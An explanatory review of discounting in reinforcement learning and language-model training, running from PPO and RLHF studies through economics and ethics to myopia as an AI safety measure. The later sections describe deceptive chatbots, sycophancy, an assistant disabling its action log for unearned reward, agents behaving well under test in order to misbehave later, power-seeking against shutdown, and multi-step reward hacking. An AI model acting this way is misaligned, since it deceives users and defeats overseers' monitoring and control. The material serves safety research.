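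In this version, agents with long horizons were also better at finding a new route. When Knox and Stone blocked the usual route after training, 9 of the 19 successful agents with γ = 0.99 still reached the goal, compared with 1 of 14 at γ = 0.9 and none at lower values. An agent with γ = 0 depends on the trainer's approval for every move, whereas a far-sighted agent can plan a new route to a place where it expects reward.

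These results depended on nearly exact planning, which is feasible in a maze of 30 cells. Knox and Stone also tried a planner that mostly updated its estimates for states near the agent, as many algorithms for larger tasks do. In the continuing maze with γ = 0.99, agents with this planner took an average of 272 steps to first reach the goal, compared with 93 for the original planner. The trainer's generous rewards probably raised the value of familiar states while unvisited ones stayed at zero, which drew the agent back to where it had already been. Raising γ did harm in the episodic task, but in the continuing one it helped agents cope with a blocked route, provided they could plan well.

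### Discounting and λ in language-model training

Language models commonly learn from *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), in which people judge responses and training makes the ones they prefer more likely. *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (Yuan, Yue and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual setup, in which each action is a *token* (a word or part of one) and the state is the text so far. The episode ends when the response ends, and the reward usually arrives only then.

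Yuan and colleagues call γ = 1 common practice in RLHF. At γ = 0.99 per token, a reward given at the end of a 1,000-token response would count for about 0.004% of its full value at the first token. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* departs from this practice and discounts on purpose.

Even with γ = 1, the final reward may hardly influence what a model learns about its early tokens. PPO, the actor-critic algorithm described in the previous section, uses a second parameter, λ (lambda), to estimate how much better an action was than expected:

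A_t = δ_t + γλδ_(t+1) + (γλ)²δ_(t+2) + …

δ_t = r_t + γV(s_(t+1)) − V(s_t)

V is the critic's estimate of a state's value, and δ_t is the reward at step t plus the change in that estimate. If γ and λ are both 1, the sum reduces to the total remaining reward minus the critic's estimate. Lowering λ reduces noise by making the result depend more on the critic's estimates just after the action and less on the actual outcome.

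γ and λ appear as a product, but they have different effects. Suppose a model makes an algebra mistake 5,000 tokens before the end of its response, and the mistake lowers its chance of a correct answer, worth 1, from 60% to 40%. With γ = 1, an accurate critic lowers its estimate by 0.2 at that very token, whatever λ is. With γ = 0.99, an accurate critic would value both states at practically zero, because the answer has a weight of about 10⁻²². A low γ changes the goal, while a low λ introduces errors only if the critic is inaccurate.

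The critic is often inaccurate because it has to learn too, and λ can slow its learning. PPO normally uses the same λ to calculate the critic's training targets. At the typical setting of 0.95, the direct contribution of the final reward shrinks to 0.6% after 100 tokens and to about 5 × 10⁻²³ after 1,000. The rest of the target comes from the critic's later estimates, so information about the reward can still spread backwards from one estimate to the next. But if the critic kept a separate value for each position, starting from zero, each round of updates would carry the information back only 1/(1−λ), or 20, tokens on average, and a response of 8,000 tokens would need about 400 rounds.

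Yuan and colleagues studied this in *long chains of thought*, the extended reasoning that a model writes before its answer. They trained a 32-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. They tested it on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a school competition. With standard PPO, its responses became much shorter soon after training began, and its accuracy fell.

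Yuan and colleagues attribute the failure partly to the fading reward and partly to the critic's starting point. Engineers often start the critic as a copy of a model trained to score complete responses. This copy tends to give lower values to less complete text, so each additional token appears to improve the response. These apparent improvements add up along the response, which gives the earliest tokens the most undeserved credit and leads the model to write less. To correct both faults, they trained the critic in advance on responses from a fixed model and set its λ to 1, while keeping a lower λ for the actor.

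The table shows the accuracy of single answers on AIME with a limit of 8,000 tokens. GRPO is a simpler algorithm that replaces the critic with a comparison between several responses to the same problem.

| Method | λ for critic | λ for actor | AIME accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard PPO | 0.95 | 0.95 | 5.6% |
| GRPO | no critic | no critic | 35.8% |
| PPO with pretrained critic | 1 | 0.9 | 34.3% |
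| PPO with pretrained critic | 1 | 0.95 | 41.3% |
| PPO with pretrained critic | 1 | 0.99 | **41.9%** |
| PPO with pretrained critic | 1 | 1 | 29.4% |

The paper's introduction gives a larger improvement, from 5.6 to 49.0, but the 49.0 comes from training with a 16,000-token limit. The table also has no run that combines a pretrained critic with λ = 0.95 for both networks. Yuan and colleagues report a run without separate λ values, but its AIME scores match those of the run with λ = 1 for both, so it is probably the same run. Their experiments show that the two corrections work well together, but not how much of the improvement came from stopping the reward from fading.

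γ was already 1, so it could not go higher. Raising λ to 1 for the critic was part of the solution, but raising it to 1 for the actor as well reduced accuracy, probably because of the extra noise.

### Rewards that count later turns

If the episode is a single response, the user's next message has no weight, whatever γ and λ are. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) argue in *CollabLLM* that this leads models to answer immediately when they should ask a question. If a user wants help with an essay but doesn't mention the tone, a finished draft may look more helpful than a question about tone, even if the user then needs several messages to correct it. Some researchers favour limiting episodes in this way as a safety measure.

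Their method scores each response by how the conversation goes afterward. A second language model plays the user and continues the conversation for up to w further turns. Each simulated conversation gets a score that combines task success, a penalty for length and a rating of how engaging the exchange was, and the reward is the average of these scores. The method applies no discount within this window and ignores everything after it.

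In one example, the user asks for a program that splits a text file into words. One response gives code that also removes common words such as "the", which the user didn't want. Another response asks about the user's preferences first. A reward for immediate helpfulness is higher for the code, and a reward for correctness is zero for both responses, since the code is wrong and the clarifying question contains no code. When the reward covers two or three turns, the question scores much higher because it leads to a correct program.

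Wu and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters and compared it with the same model prompted to ask questions. With one of their training methods, the similarity of its documents to the intended text rose from 35.0 to 36.8 on a 100-point scale. The share of working programs rose from 11.0% to 13.0%, and accuracy on mathematics problems rose from 12.5% to 16.5%. These absolute gains are modest, and the paper's headline gain of 18.5% is the average relative improvement.

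A further comparison on the document task varied only the reward's horizon. A reward that scored only the immediate response did worse than rewards that covered the next one, two or three turns. Longer windows were generally better, but Wu and colleagues chose two turns to limit the amount of simulation.

They also asked 201 people to write a document with one of three assistants, over at least eight turns. Satisfaction was 17.6% higher with the new model, and people spent 10.4% less time than with the original one. Ratings of the original model fell between the sixth and ninth turns, while ratings of the new model rose as the conversation went on.

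The training also made the model ask unnecessary questions. On a separate set of questions, it asked for clarification in 53% of the ambiguous cases, up from 16%, but it answered only 72% of the unambiguous questions directly, down from 90%. Even with a longer horizon, training still has to give the right weight to the burden each question puts on the user, and a simulated user may be more patient than a real one.

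Raising γ could not have produced this change, because the later turns were outside the episode. If a whole conversation becomes one episode, both γ and the length of a step start to matter. Over eight turns of 200 tokens each, a γ of 0.99 preserves 92% of a reward's weight if applied per turn, but only about one ten-millionth if applied per token.

### Feedback before and after the outcome

Even an episode that covers a whole conversation may end before the user acts on the advice. A rating given at that point depends on the user's prediction of how things will turn out, and the model can influence that prediction. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether training on such ratings encourages a model to create false optimism.

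In Liang and colleagues' main task, a chatbot advises a customer choosing between three products. The customer needs a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, but only the chatbot can see the full specifications. The customer's *true utility* is 0 if they buy nothing and −1 if they buy a product that lacks the feature. Otherwise it is the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so the best possible purchase scores 1.

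A larger language model played the customer and judged the chatbot's answers. In one version of the training, it judged them at the end of the conversation. In the hindsight version, it judged them after making a decision and receiving information about the simulated outcome, such as whether the product had the required feature.

With immediate feedback, the customer's satisfaction rose during training while true utility fell below zero. In one case the chatbot claimed that two of the three televisions had 8K resolution, when none did. With hindsight feedback, satisfaction and true utility rose together. Simulated outcomes are enough for this to work, because they come from a model of the world that doesn't depend on what the chatbot has claimed. The chatbot therefore cannot improve an outcome by describing a product falsely.

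Liang and colleagues then tested the trained chatbots on 200 people in a simulated shop:

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Before they knew the outcome, participants rated the two chatbots almost equally. A company that collected ratings only at that stage would have had no reason to prefer the honest one. The participants chose from a few fixed questions, and the chatbots' answers were prepared in advance, so the differences may not be as large in a real shop. The consequences were also unusually simple, because a product either had the feature or lacked it. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that longer and more complicated chains of consequences would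 need more elaborate simulations.

A higher γ would not have helped the chatbot trained on immediate feedback, because its training included no later reward to discount. Hindsight feedback includes the later outcome in the reward for the conversation itself, so that outcome is not discounted for the delay. If the designers had instead added the customer's disappointment as a separate negative reward a month later, γ would have determined how much it counted.

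OpenAI described a similar problem in ChatGPT. On 25 April 2025, it released an update that made its GPT-4o model noticeably more *sycophantic*, or eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

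OpenAI explained GPT-4o's sycophancy by saying that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. In the same statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on the company's community forum, OpenAI said that it uses signals such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to train its models. A user may like a flattering reply and regret following it a week later, but the rating reflects only the first reaction.

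OpenAI's explanation agrees with the results of Liang and colleagues, but it is weaker evidence because OpenAI was diagnosing a fault in its own product, whereas Liang and colleagues compared chatbots that differed in when the feedback was given. OpenAI's planned remedies included changing its training techniques and the model's standing instructions, and adding more safeguards for honesty. Raising γ would not have corrected a rating that a user gave to a single reply on first reading it. OpenAI would have needed to find out how users fared later and include that in the reward.

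## When counting the future for less is justified

Apart from the statistical reasons for training with a low γ, a designer could argue that later rewards really do deserve less weight. They may never arrive, forecasts of them are often wrong, and some economists hold that a benefit matters less simply because it comes later. Each reason supports a certain weight for an event one minute away, and we can compare that weight with the 0.24% the car gives it at γ = 0.99.

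### Discounting as a chance of not surviving

Suppose a process can stop for good at any moment, so that later rewards never arrive. The case for a constant discount factor then needs four premises:

1. After each step, the process ends with probability h.
2. This probability is known, and it is the same in every state and after every action.
3. The end has a value of zero, and so does everything after it.
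4. A reward that does arrive counts in full, however late it is.

Under these premises, the weight of a reward n steps ahead is its chance of arriving, (1 − h)^n, which is the equivalence described with the effective horizon. If h is 1%, γ is exactly 0.99. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* credits the argument to a 1998 paper by Sozou and states it using a *hazard rate* λ, the chance per unit of time that the process ends. The chance of surviving until time t is e^(−λt), so λ equals the discount rate ρ from the conversion to seconds.

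The argument is valid, but a 1% hazard per step is far too high for a car. At ten steps a second, a car would last ten seconds on average, and only one in 416 would last a minute. If a real car runs for 10,000 hours on average before something ends its service, the hazard h is about 0.000000003 per step, and an event one minute away keeps 99.9998% of its weight.

The third premise is also doubtful. A car that crashes earns no further reward, but its passengers may be injured, and a value of zero leaves that out. If the car loses 1 at every step until it arrives, a value of zero even makes an early crash attractive, because crashing stops the losses.

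A designer also has to avoid counting the risk twice. If the simulator ends the episode at a crash, the expected return already leaves out the rewards that the crash prevents. Setting γ to 0.99 to account for crashes then reduces later rewards a second time for the same risk.

### Hazards that depend on the agent's actions

The formal version of the survival argument assumes that the hazard multiplies the probability of every transition by the same factor, whatever the agent does. But the risk of a catastrophe usually depends on the agent's actions. For example, at each step, a careful driving style might earn 1 with a hazard of 0.0001, while a hasty style earns 1.1 with a hazard of 0.001.

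| Method of valuing the future | Careful style | Hasty style |
|---|---|---|
| Real hazards, no discounting | **10,000** | 1,100 |
| γ = 0.9995 in place of both hazards | 2,000 | **2,200** |
| γ = 0.99 in place of both hazards | 100 | **110** |
| Real hazards and γ = 0.99 | 99.0 | **100.1** |

The careful style is worth nine times as much because the car lasts ten times as long. But if one γ stands in for both hazards, the hasty style scores higher at every value of γ, since 1.1/(1−γ) is larger than 1/(1−γ). The designer has replaced the risk the car should avoid with a constant that its choices cannot affect. Adding the real hazards to the model helps only if γ is above about 0.991. At 0.99, the car still gives too little weight to the many steps of driving it would lose by driving hastily.

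A discount factor that varies with the action solves this problem. With a factor of 0.9999 for careful driving and 0.999 for hasty driving, the returns are again 10,000 and 1,100. Each factor is now the chance that the car survives a step when driven that way.

### What rational preferences require

The case for a constant γ would be stronger if every rational agent had to have one. Pitis (2019) tested this in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* by deriving the form of discounting that follows from seven axioms about preferences. These preferences are over *prospects*, each of which combines a starting state with a policy to follow from then on.

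Four of the axioms are the usual conditions of expected-utility theory, such as the rule that an agent cannot prefer one prospect to a second and also the second to the first. The remaining three concern time. The agent must be indifferent between two policies that differ only in situations that never arise. Its ranking of later plans must be the same just before an action as just after it, which Pitis calls *dynamic consistency*. Finally, what happens after step n must matter less and less as n grows.

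From these axioms Pitis derives

U(s, a, Π) = R(s, a) + Γ(s, a) · E[U(s′, Π)]

The left side is the utility of taking action a in state s and then following policy Π. R is a reward, s′ is the next state, E is the average over possible next states, and Γ is a discount that may depend on both the state and the action. The proof fixes one state and one action. Dynamic consistency requires the utilities before and after the action to rank all later plans the same way. In expected-utility theory, two scales that rank all gambles alike can differ only by a positive multiplier and an added constant, as Celsius and Fahrenheit do. The constant becomes R and the multiplier becomes Γ. The proof does not require the multiplier to be the same for other states or actions.

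Pitis's result shows that agents without a constant γ below 1 can be rational, but not that an agent with one is irrational, since that agent also satisfies all seven axioms. In Pitis's example, someone walks beside a cliff forever on one of three parallel paths, and can jump down to a lower path but never climb back up. Staying on the high path has a utility of 50, the middle path 0 and the low path 100. Given the utilities Pitis assigns to several routes with jumps, these preferences satisfy the axioms, but no constant γ can reproduce them. At γ = 0.9, the rewards that fit the best routes give the high path a utility of −30 and the middle path −20, which reverses their order.

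Γ can even exceed 1 for some actions, provided that discounting prevails in the long run. Meyer and Epstein had ruled this out because an agent that repeated such an action forever would see its utility grow without limit. Pitis replies that the agent may be unable to repeat the action, just as a chess player can't make the same pawn move on every turn. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) also lets the discount vary from step to step, but keeps it between 0 and 1. Its additional axiom states that putting the same experience in front of two alternatives multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor that depends only on that experience. The axioms don't require any discounting, since this factor may be 1 everywhere, in which case the agent does not mind which of two equally likely histories is delayed.

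A designer can still obtain the right behaviour with a constant γ by changing the rewards. Pitis proves that for any γ below 1 there is exactly one reward function that reproduces the utility of the best policy and of every single departure from it:

R(s, a) = U*(s, a) − γ · E[U*(s′)]

where U* is the utility of acting as well as possible from then on. For the two driving styles at γ = 0.99, a careful step must earn 10,000 − 9,900 = 100. A hasty step followed by careful driving has a utility of 1.1 + 0.999 × 10,000 = 9,991.1, so it must earn 91.1. The hasty step originally earned more than the careful one and now earns less, because its reward includes the long-term danger. But the designer needs to know the best long-term utilities to calculate these rewards, and finding them was the agent's job. The rewards may also rank two imperfect policies in the wrong order, as in the cliff example,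 and trained agents are usually imperfect.

### Uncertainty about the hazard

If the designer doesn't know the hazard rate, discounting at the average rate gives the wrong weights. Suppose the rate is equally likely to be 0.1005 or 0.001 per second and stays the same for the whole drive. The chance of surviving a minute is 0.0024 at the high rate and 0.94 at the low one, so the right weight for a reward a minute away is their average, 0.47. Discounting at the average rate of 0.0508 would give a weight of only 0.05.

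| Delay | Average of the two survival chances | Survival at the average rate | Constant rate that gives the correct weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 0.952 | 0.951 | 0.050 |
| 10 s | 0.678 | 0.602 | 0.039 |
| 60 s | 0.472 | 0.048 | 0.013 |
| 600 s | 0.274 | 6 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 0.002 |

The values in the last column fall because the dangerous case adds almost nothing to the probability of surviving for long. If the car is still running after a minute, the probability that it faces the low hazard has risen from 50% to 99.7%. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* illustrates this with a stranger who offers a million dollars today or 1.1 million tomorrow. Many people take the million because they doubt the promise. But if the offer is a million in 365 days or 1.1 million in 366, many would wait the extra day, since a promise that has held for a year will probably hold for one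 more day.

The weights depend on how the possible hazards are distributed, as well as on their average. If the hazard λ follows an exponential distribution with mean k, averaging e^(−λt) over it gives exactly 1/(1 + kt), the hyperbolic formula that led to inconsistent plans earlier. With the same mean as above, this formula gives an event one minute away a weight of 0.25. If instead every hazard from zero to twice that mean is equally likely, the weight is 0.16.

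An agent that learns from its own survival need not be inconsistent. Once the car in the two-hazard example has survived one minute, it should give an event a further minute away a weight of 0.94. If it instead went back to assuming a 50% chance of each hazard, it would use a weight of 0.47 and might abandon a good plan for no reason. Uncertainty about the hazard therefore justifies hyperbolic weights at the outset, but not starting over with them at every step.

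Whether the hazard persists also matters. If one of the two rates were picked at random every second, the average chance of surviving each second would be 0.952. This would give ordinary exponential discounting, with a weight of 0.952^60, or about 0.05, after a minute.

*Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* tests the idea in a simulation called Pathworld, where the agent chooses one path. Path i takes i² steps and ends with a reward of i. Each episode has its own hidden hazard, drawn from an exponential distribution with k = 0.05 per step. A 100-step path with a reward of 10 is worth 1.67 on average, but an agent with γ = 0.975 values it at 0.80. Across all paths, the hyperbolic agent's mean squared error was 0.002, compared with 0.566 for the best single γ.

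The hyperbolic agent had been given the correct distribution of hazards. When k was set to twice the true value, its error was 0.493. When k was set to half the true value, its error was 0.814, which is worse than that of the best single γ. When the hazards came from a uniform distribution instead, the errors were nearly equal, at 0.235 for the hyperbolic agent and 0.266 for γ = 0.975. A well-chosen γ had also picked the best path in the original test. On a set of Atari games with no added hazard, acting on hyperbolic values made no significant difference.

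In 1998, the economist Martin Weitzman applied the same averaging to the far future. He argued that if nobody knows which interest rate will hold over the coming centuries, one should average the discount factors, not the rates. Suppose 1% and 7% a year are equally likely. A loss in 100 years then has a weight of 0.18, equivalent to a rate of 1.7%, whereas the average rate of 4% would give a weight of 0.018. For a loss in 400 years, the equivalent rate is 1.2%, and it continues to fall towards 1%, the lower of the two rates, as the loss moves further into the future.

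None of this brings the car's weight at one minute close to 0.24%. The weight of 0.47 is based on an even chance that the car will last ten seconds on average. If that chance is 1%, the weight is 0.93.

### Unreliable forecasts

A driver sees a pothole, judges it to be small, and discovers too late that it is large. Gabaix and Laibson (2022) use this example in *Myopia and Discounting* to show how poor foresight can look like indifference to the future. The driver cared about the impact and would have braked if the forecast had been better.

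In their model, a perfectly patient agent receives a noisy signal of what a future event is worth. The further away the event, the noisier the signal. The agent also knows how much such events are usually worth, and the best estimate combines the two:

estimate = μ + D(t) · (signal − μ)

Here μ is the usual value and D(t) is the weight on the signal. If the variance of the noise grows in proportion to the delay t, then D(t) = 1/(1 + αt), which is again the hyperbolic formula. α is the variance added per period divided by the variance among such events. With α = 0.1 and μ = 1, events ten periods away that are truly worth 3, 0.5 and −1 appear on average to be worth 2, 0.75 and 0.

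The estimates move towards the usual value, whereas γ moves every later reward towards zero. The two adjustments agree only if the usual value is zero. Suppose a car is approaching an icy stretch where the usual result is −20, and a noisy forecast for this crossing is 0. If D is one half, the best estimate is −10, so a patient agent should be more cautious than if it trusted the forecast, but discounting would leave the forecast at 0.

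If a forecast is exact, D is 1 at any distance. When a car's map shows that the exit is 1.7 kilometres ahead, there is no reason to count a missed exit for less. Forecasts that average over everything that may happen shouldn't be corrected by γ either, since a well-calibrated average already reflects the uncertainty.

Even very poor forecasts wouldn't justify the car's weights. α would have to be about 6.9 per second for D to fall to 0.0024 after 60 seconds. D would then be 0.13 after one second, and a car with forecasts that poor could hardly stay on the road.

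Gabaix and Laibson conclude that this kind of discounting has no bearing on how much the future should matter. It shrinks as the agent gains experience or has more time to think, and it would vanish with full information. They cite Blanchard and Hayden (2015), in which monkeys discounted by about 10% per second, close to the car's rate, when facing an abstract choice on a computer screen. In a foraging task with the same timing, they hardly discounted at all, so their apparent impatience came mostly from not understanding the abstract task.

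### Pure time preference

*Pure time preference* means valuing a benefit less only because it comes later, even if it is certain to arrive and nobody's circumstances have changed. Ramsey (1928), in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, called this "ethically indefensible" and blamed it on a weak imagination. His analysis of how much of its income a nation should save assumed that no disaster would destroy the savings, so his objection doesn't rule out discounting a benefit because it may never arrive. Ramsey hadn't always objected to pure time preference. In a 1925 talk, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics*, he said that he applied perspective to time as well as space, and that the end of the world had almost no present value.

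The philosopher Derek Parfit argued against discounting for time in *Energy Policy and the Further Future*, and later restated the case with the economist Tyler Cowen. He considers deaths from escaped radiation. At a discount rate of 5% a year, one death next year counts for as much as about 285 million deaths in 400 years. Parfit says more than a billion, but that would take about 425 years. If we think the later deaths are less likely, perhaps because medicine will have found a remedy, we should discount for their lower probability, which doesn't fall by a fixed percentage every year. Parfit argues that if the deaths do occur, they matter just as much.

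He treats the other common reasons in the same way. Money received early can earn interest, but people cannot reinvest their enjoyment of a beautiful landscape. Our successors may be richer, but then the reason to give them less is their wealth, and some of them may be poor. We may owe more to our children than to strangers, but this priority should level off after some generations and shouldn't justify causing deaths. In each case, delay is only roughly correlated with what matters. The same is true of distance in space, and nobody proposes to discount harms at a fixed rate per mile.

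Defenders of a positive rate point to people's choices. Savers demand interest, and most people prefer a reward now to the same reward later. If a government valued the future more highly than its citizens do, it would seem to be overruling them. Parfit replies that whether a majority should get its way is a separate question from whether the majority is right. In Gabaix and Laibson's model, perfectly patient people with poor foresight would make the same choices, so those choices are weaker evidence that people care less about the future.

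A more serious difficulty is that a zero rate can require very high saving, as Ramsey's own calculation shows. Under his rule, the amount saved multiplied by the value of an extra pound spent must equal the gap between the highest attainable level of enjoyment and the present one. In his illustration, the highest level is 8. A family with £500 a year that spends £200 has a level of 3, and an extra pound spent is then worth about 1/60. The gap is 5, and 300 × 1/60 is also 5, so the family should save £300, or 60% of its income. Ramsey admitted that this was far more than anyone would normally suggest.

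At a zero discount rate, a benefit of 1 a year forever has an infinite total, so it would justify any finite sacrifice today. Parfit argues that no generation has to sacrifice more than a certain amount, and that we should state this limit directly instead of discounting the future. A discount rate would also affect choices that involve no extra sacrifice. If we could prevent either a small disaster soon or a large one later with the same effort, a high enough rate would lead us to prevent the small one.

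A small rate based on risk also makes the infinite total finite. At 0.1% a year, the endless benefit is worth 1,000. *Principled Utility Discounting Under Risk* defends a positive rate on grounds of probability and uses it to answer some of the objections about excessive demands. Mogensen, in *The only ethical argument for positive delta*, reports broad agreement among moral philosophers that the rate of pure time preference should be zero, but suggests that they may have neglected *agent-relative reasons*, which depend on a person's own relationship to those affected. Parfit's point about causing deaths challenges this defence. The defence also depends on kinship and similar ties, so it doesn't justify discounting by a car whose passenger is the same person a minute later.

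### A loss in a hundred years

The choice of discount rate matters a lot in climate policy. The Stern Review, a 2006 report for the British government led by the economist Nicholas Stern, discounted future well-being at 0.1% a year. The economist William Nordhaus used 1.5% in his model of the climate and the economy. A loss of well-being 100 years from now keeps e^(−0.1), or about 0.90, of its weight at Stern's rate and e^(−1.5), or about 0.22, at Nordhaus's.

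Stern's rate represents the chance that humanity will not survive, so it falls under the survival argument and involves no pure time preference. It implies a chance of extinction of almost 10% per century. If a policy changes that chance, a fixed rate doesn't capture the benefit, just as a single γ didn't capture the difference between the careful and the hasty car. Nordhaus wanted his model to match the returns people actually require on their savings, so his case relies on observed choices.

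Both rates are only one part of the discount on money. Greaves, in *Discounting for climate change*, surveys the debate over the standard formula, the Ramsey equation:

r = δ + ηg

The discount rate for money, r, is the sum of the rate for well-being, δ, and an allowance for growing wealth, ηg. The growth rate of consumption is g, and η measures how quickly an extra pound loses value as people become richer. If η is 1, an extra pound is worth half as much to someone who consumes twice as much, and if η is 2, a quarter as much. Stern used 1 and Nordhaus 2. The table assumes growth of 2% a year in both cases, which makes people 7.4 times as rich after a century.

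| | Stern | Nordhaus |
|---|---|---|
| Weight from δ alone | 0.90 | 0.22 |
| Weight from growing wealth alone | 0.14 | 0.018 |
| Weight of a money loss in 100 years | 0.12 | 0.004 |

The money loss counts for about 30 times as much under Stern's assumptions, with a factor of 4 coming from the difference in δ and a factor of more than 7 from the difference in η. Someone who rejects pure time preference can therefore still discount future money heavily. The discount for greater wealth doesn't apply to a death, though, and it reverses if people become poorer. If consumption shrank by 1% a year and η were 1, a pound lost in 100 years would count for 2.7 times as much as a pound lost now, before applying δ.

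Nobody becomes noticeably richer during a one-minute drive, and even Nordhaus's discount rate of 1.5% a year lowers the weight of an event at the end of it by only about three parts in a hundred million. The car's discount rate, 0.1005 per second, is about 200 million times as high.

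## Short-sightedness as a safety measure

Some AI safety researchers want certain agents to neglect the future because they worry about what a capable agent would do with a long horizon. If the agent's reward doesn't quite match what its designers want, it may get more reward by deceiving them or disabling a safeguard. Such schemes usually reduce reward at first and increase it later, so an agent that gives later rewards little or no weight has less reason to try them.

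Suppose an office assistant program makes one decision a minute. If it switches off the log of its actions, it loses 1 in reward now, but the missing log lets it collect an unearned reward of 50 a week (10,080 steps) later. At γ = 0.9999, the 50 is worth about 18 now, so the program switches off the log. At γ = 0.99, the 50 is worth about 5 × 10⁻⁴³ now, so the program leaves the log on.

A γ between 0 and 1 still allows schemes whose rewards come soon or are very large. Designers who want a stricter limit can set γ to 0, so that only the reward for the next action counts. They can also leave γ high and end the episode early. *Non-myopia stories*, a forum post collecting arguments on this subject, uses the term *episodic myopia* for a model that optimizes only for reward in the current training episode. Its running example is a stamp-collecting program that receives its reward at the end of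 each day. The program has no reason to hide stamps for tomorrow, but in the morning it may still plan a theft for the afternoon. Language models that learn from single responses already have this kind of episode limit.

Both methods make it hard to teach an agent anything that takes time. Another option is to reinforce each action only for its immediate reward, but include in that reward an overseer's judgement of the action's long-term effects. The overseer may be a person or another AI system.

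The episode boundary also matters for training. According to *Non-myopia stories*, a model that cares about what happens after the episode might behave well only to limit how much training changes it. It might also avoid trying out behaviour it doesn't want training to reinforce.

### Power-seeking and γ

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) formalizes the worry about long horizons. It defines a state's *power* as the best return an agent could get from there, averaged over many possible reward functions and rescaled so that it doesn't grow with the horizon. Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in one state forever then has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. An agent that can settle in either of two states has a power of 2/3, the average of the better of two draws.

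Suppose an agent can either shut down and stay in that state forever, or pass through d other states and then settle in the best of nine final states. With random rewards as before, the average reward is 0.5 along the way and 0.9 in the best final state. The chance that shutting down is the better choice is then 0.5 − 0.4γ^d, which rises as γ falls.

| γ | Chance that shutdown is optimal, d = 1 | Chance that shutdown is optimal, d = 600 |
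|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 14% | 50% |
| 0.99 | 10.4% | 49.9% |
| 0.999 | 10.0% | 28% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% |

A discount factor γ of 0.99 removes almost all of an agent's incentive to stay switched on if the benefits take 600 steps to arrive, but very little if they arrive immediately.

Turner and colleagues take any reward function, consider every way of reassigning its rewards to the states, and count how many of these versions make each action optimal. Their theorems therefore don't assume random rewards. For every γ from 0 to 1, the action that keeps more options open is optimal in more versions if the futures it makes possible include a copy of those the other action makes possible. Few tasks have that exact symmetry. At γ = 1, where only the long-run average reward matters, a weaker condition is enough, and it covers many tasks in which the agent can shut down. In the video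 game Pac-Man, for example, most reward functions, including ones unrelated to the game's score, make it optimal to avoid being caught by a ghost.

The proof is less complete for γ slightly below 1. An action that leads to strictly more power at γ = 1 still does so at values close enough to 1, but Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal policies there tend to gather resources at the expense of other agents. All their results concern optimal policies in tasks with finitely many states, whereas trained agents are rarely optimal and designers don't pick rewards at random.

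Lowering γ may also change the kind of power an agent seeks. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) suggests that greedier optimal policies might accumulate short-term power, while Blackwell-optimal ones might accumulate long-term power. An agent with a one-hour horizon could still seek control over whatever affects its reward within that hour.

### A proposed ban on long-term planning agents

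*Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, *Science*, 2024) argues that governments should not permit developers to build sufficiently capable long-term planning agents, and should strictly control the resources needed to build them. The paper argues that long-term planners in general, including those built without reinforcement learning, have an incentive to deceive people and escape human control.

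Their proposal rests on the claim that tests are unlikely to reveal these tendencies in a sufficiently capable agent. *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), a summary by CHAI, the research centre where Cohen was a fellow, describes the dilemma that testers may have to give a system an opportunity to bypass human control to find out whether it would try.

An agent that values future rewards may behave well during a test so that it can misbehave later. Suppose it could gain a reward of 1 a day by misbehaving, but testers would withdraw the agent if they saw this. By behaving well throughout a seven-day test, it gives up a week of these rewards but can then collect them for years. An agent that counts only today's reward has no reason to wait, so its behaviour in the test is better evidence of what it will do later.

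*AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) finds the case against building such agents compelling. It says they could plan over long periods far more effectively than people, and warns that better reasoning could eventually lead to them. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents pose Catastrophic Risks*, list long-term planning, deception and persuasion among the abilities that leading AI systems were rapidly developing. A ban would therefore have to stop a trend already under way. Regulators would also have to decide which agents are "sufficiently capable", and the ban would cover agents that use a long horizon for harmless work.

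### How MONA works

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to keep some long-term planning without rewarding an agent for its long-term results. The method, "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval", was developed at Google DeepMind and targets *reward hacking*, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want. In *multi-step* reward hacking, the high return depends on at least two steps, none of which is enough by itself. For example, an agent might block a camera and then do something the camera would have recorded.

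MONA training works as follows:

1. The designers divide the task into steps, such as single turns of a conversation. Each step should be small enough for the overseer to evaluate accurately.
2. The agent takes an action and receives any reward that the task gives immediately.
3. The overseer adds an approval score, which estimates how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer must not base this score on what actually happens next.
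4. Training makes the action more or less likely according to the sum of these two numbers. Rewards from later steps have no effect on it.

An ordinary agent maximises the expected discounted return. A MONA agent instead chooses the action that maximises

immediate reward + overseer's approval

This method sets γ = 0 but gives the agent a more informative reward. The agent can still carry out a long plan if the overseer approves of each step when the agent takes it. Farquhar and colleagues prove that the agent has an incentive to influence the present state, reward and approval, but not later ones. It may therefore still try to mislead the overseer about the current action.

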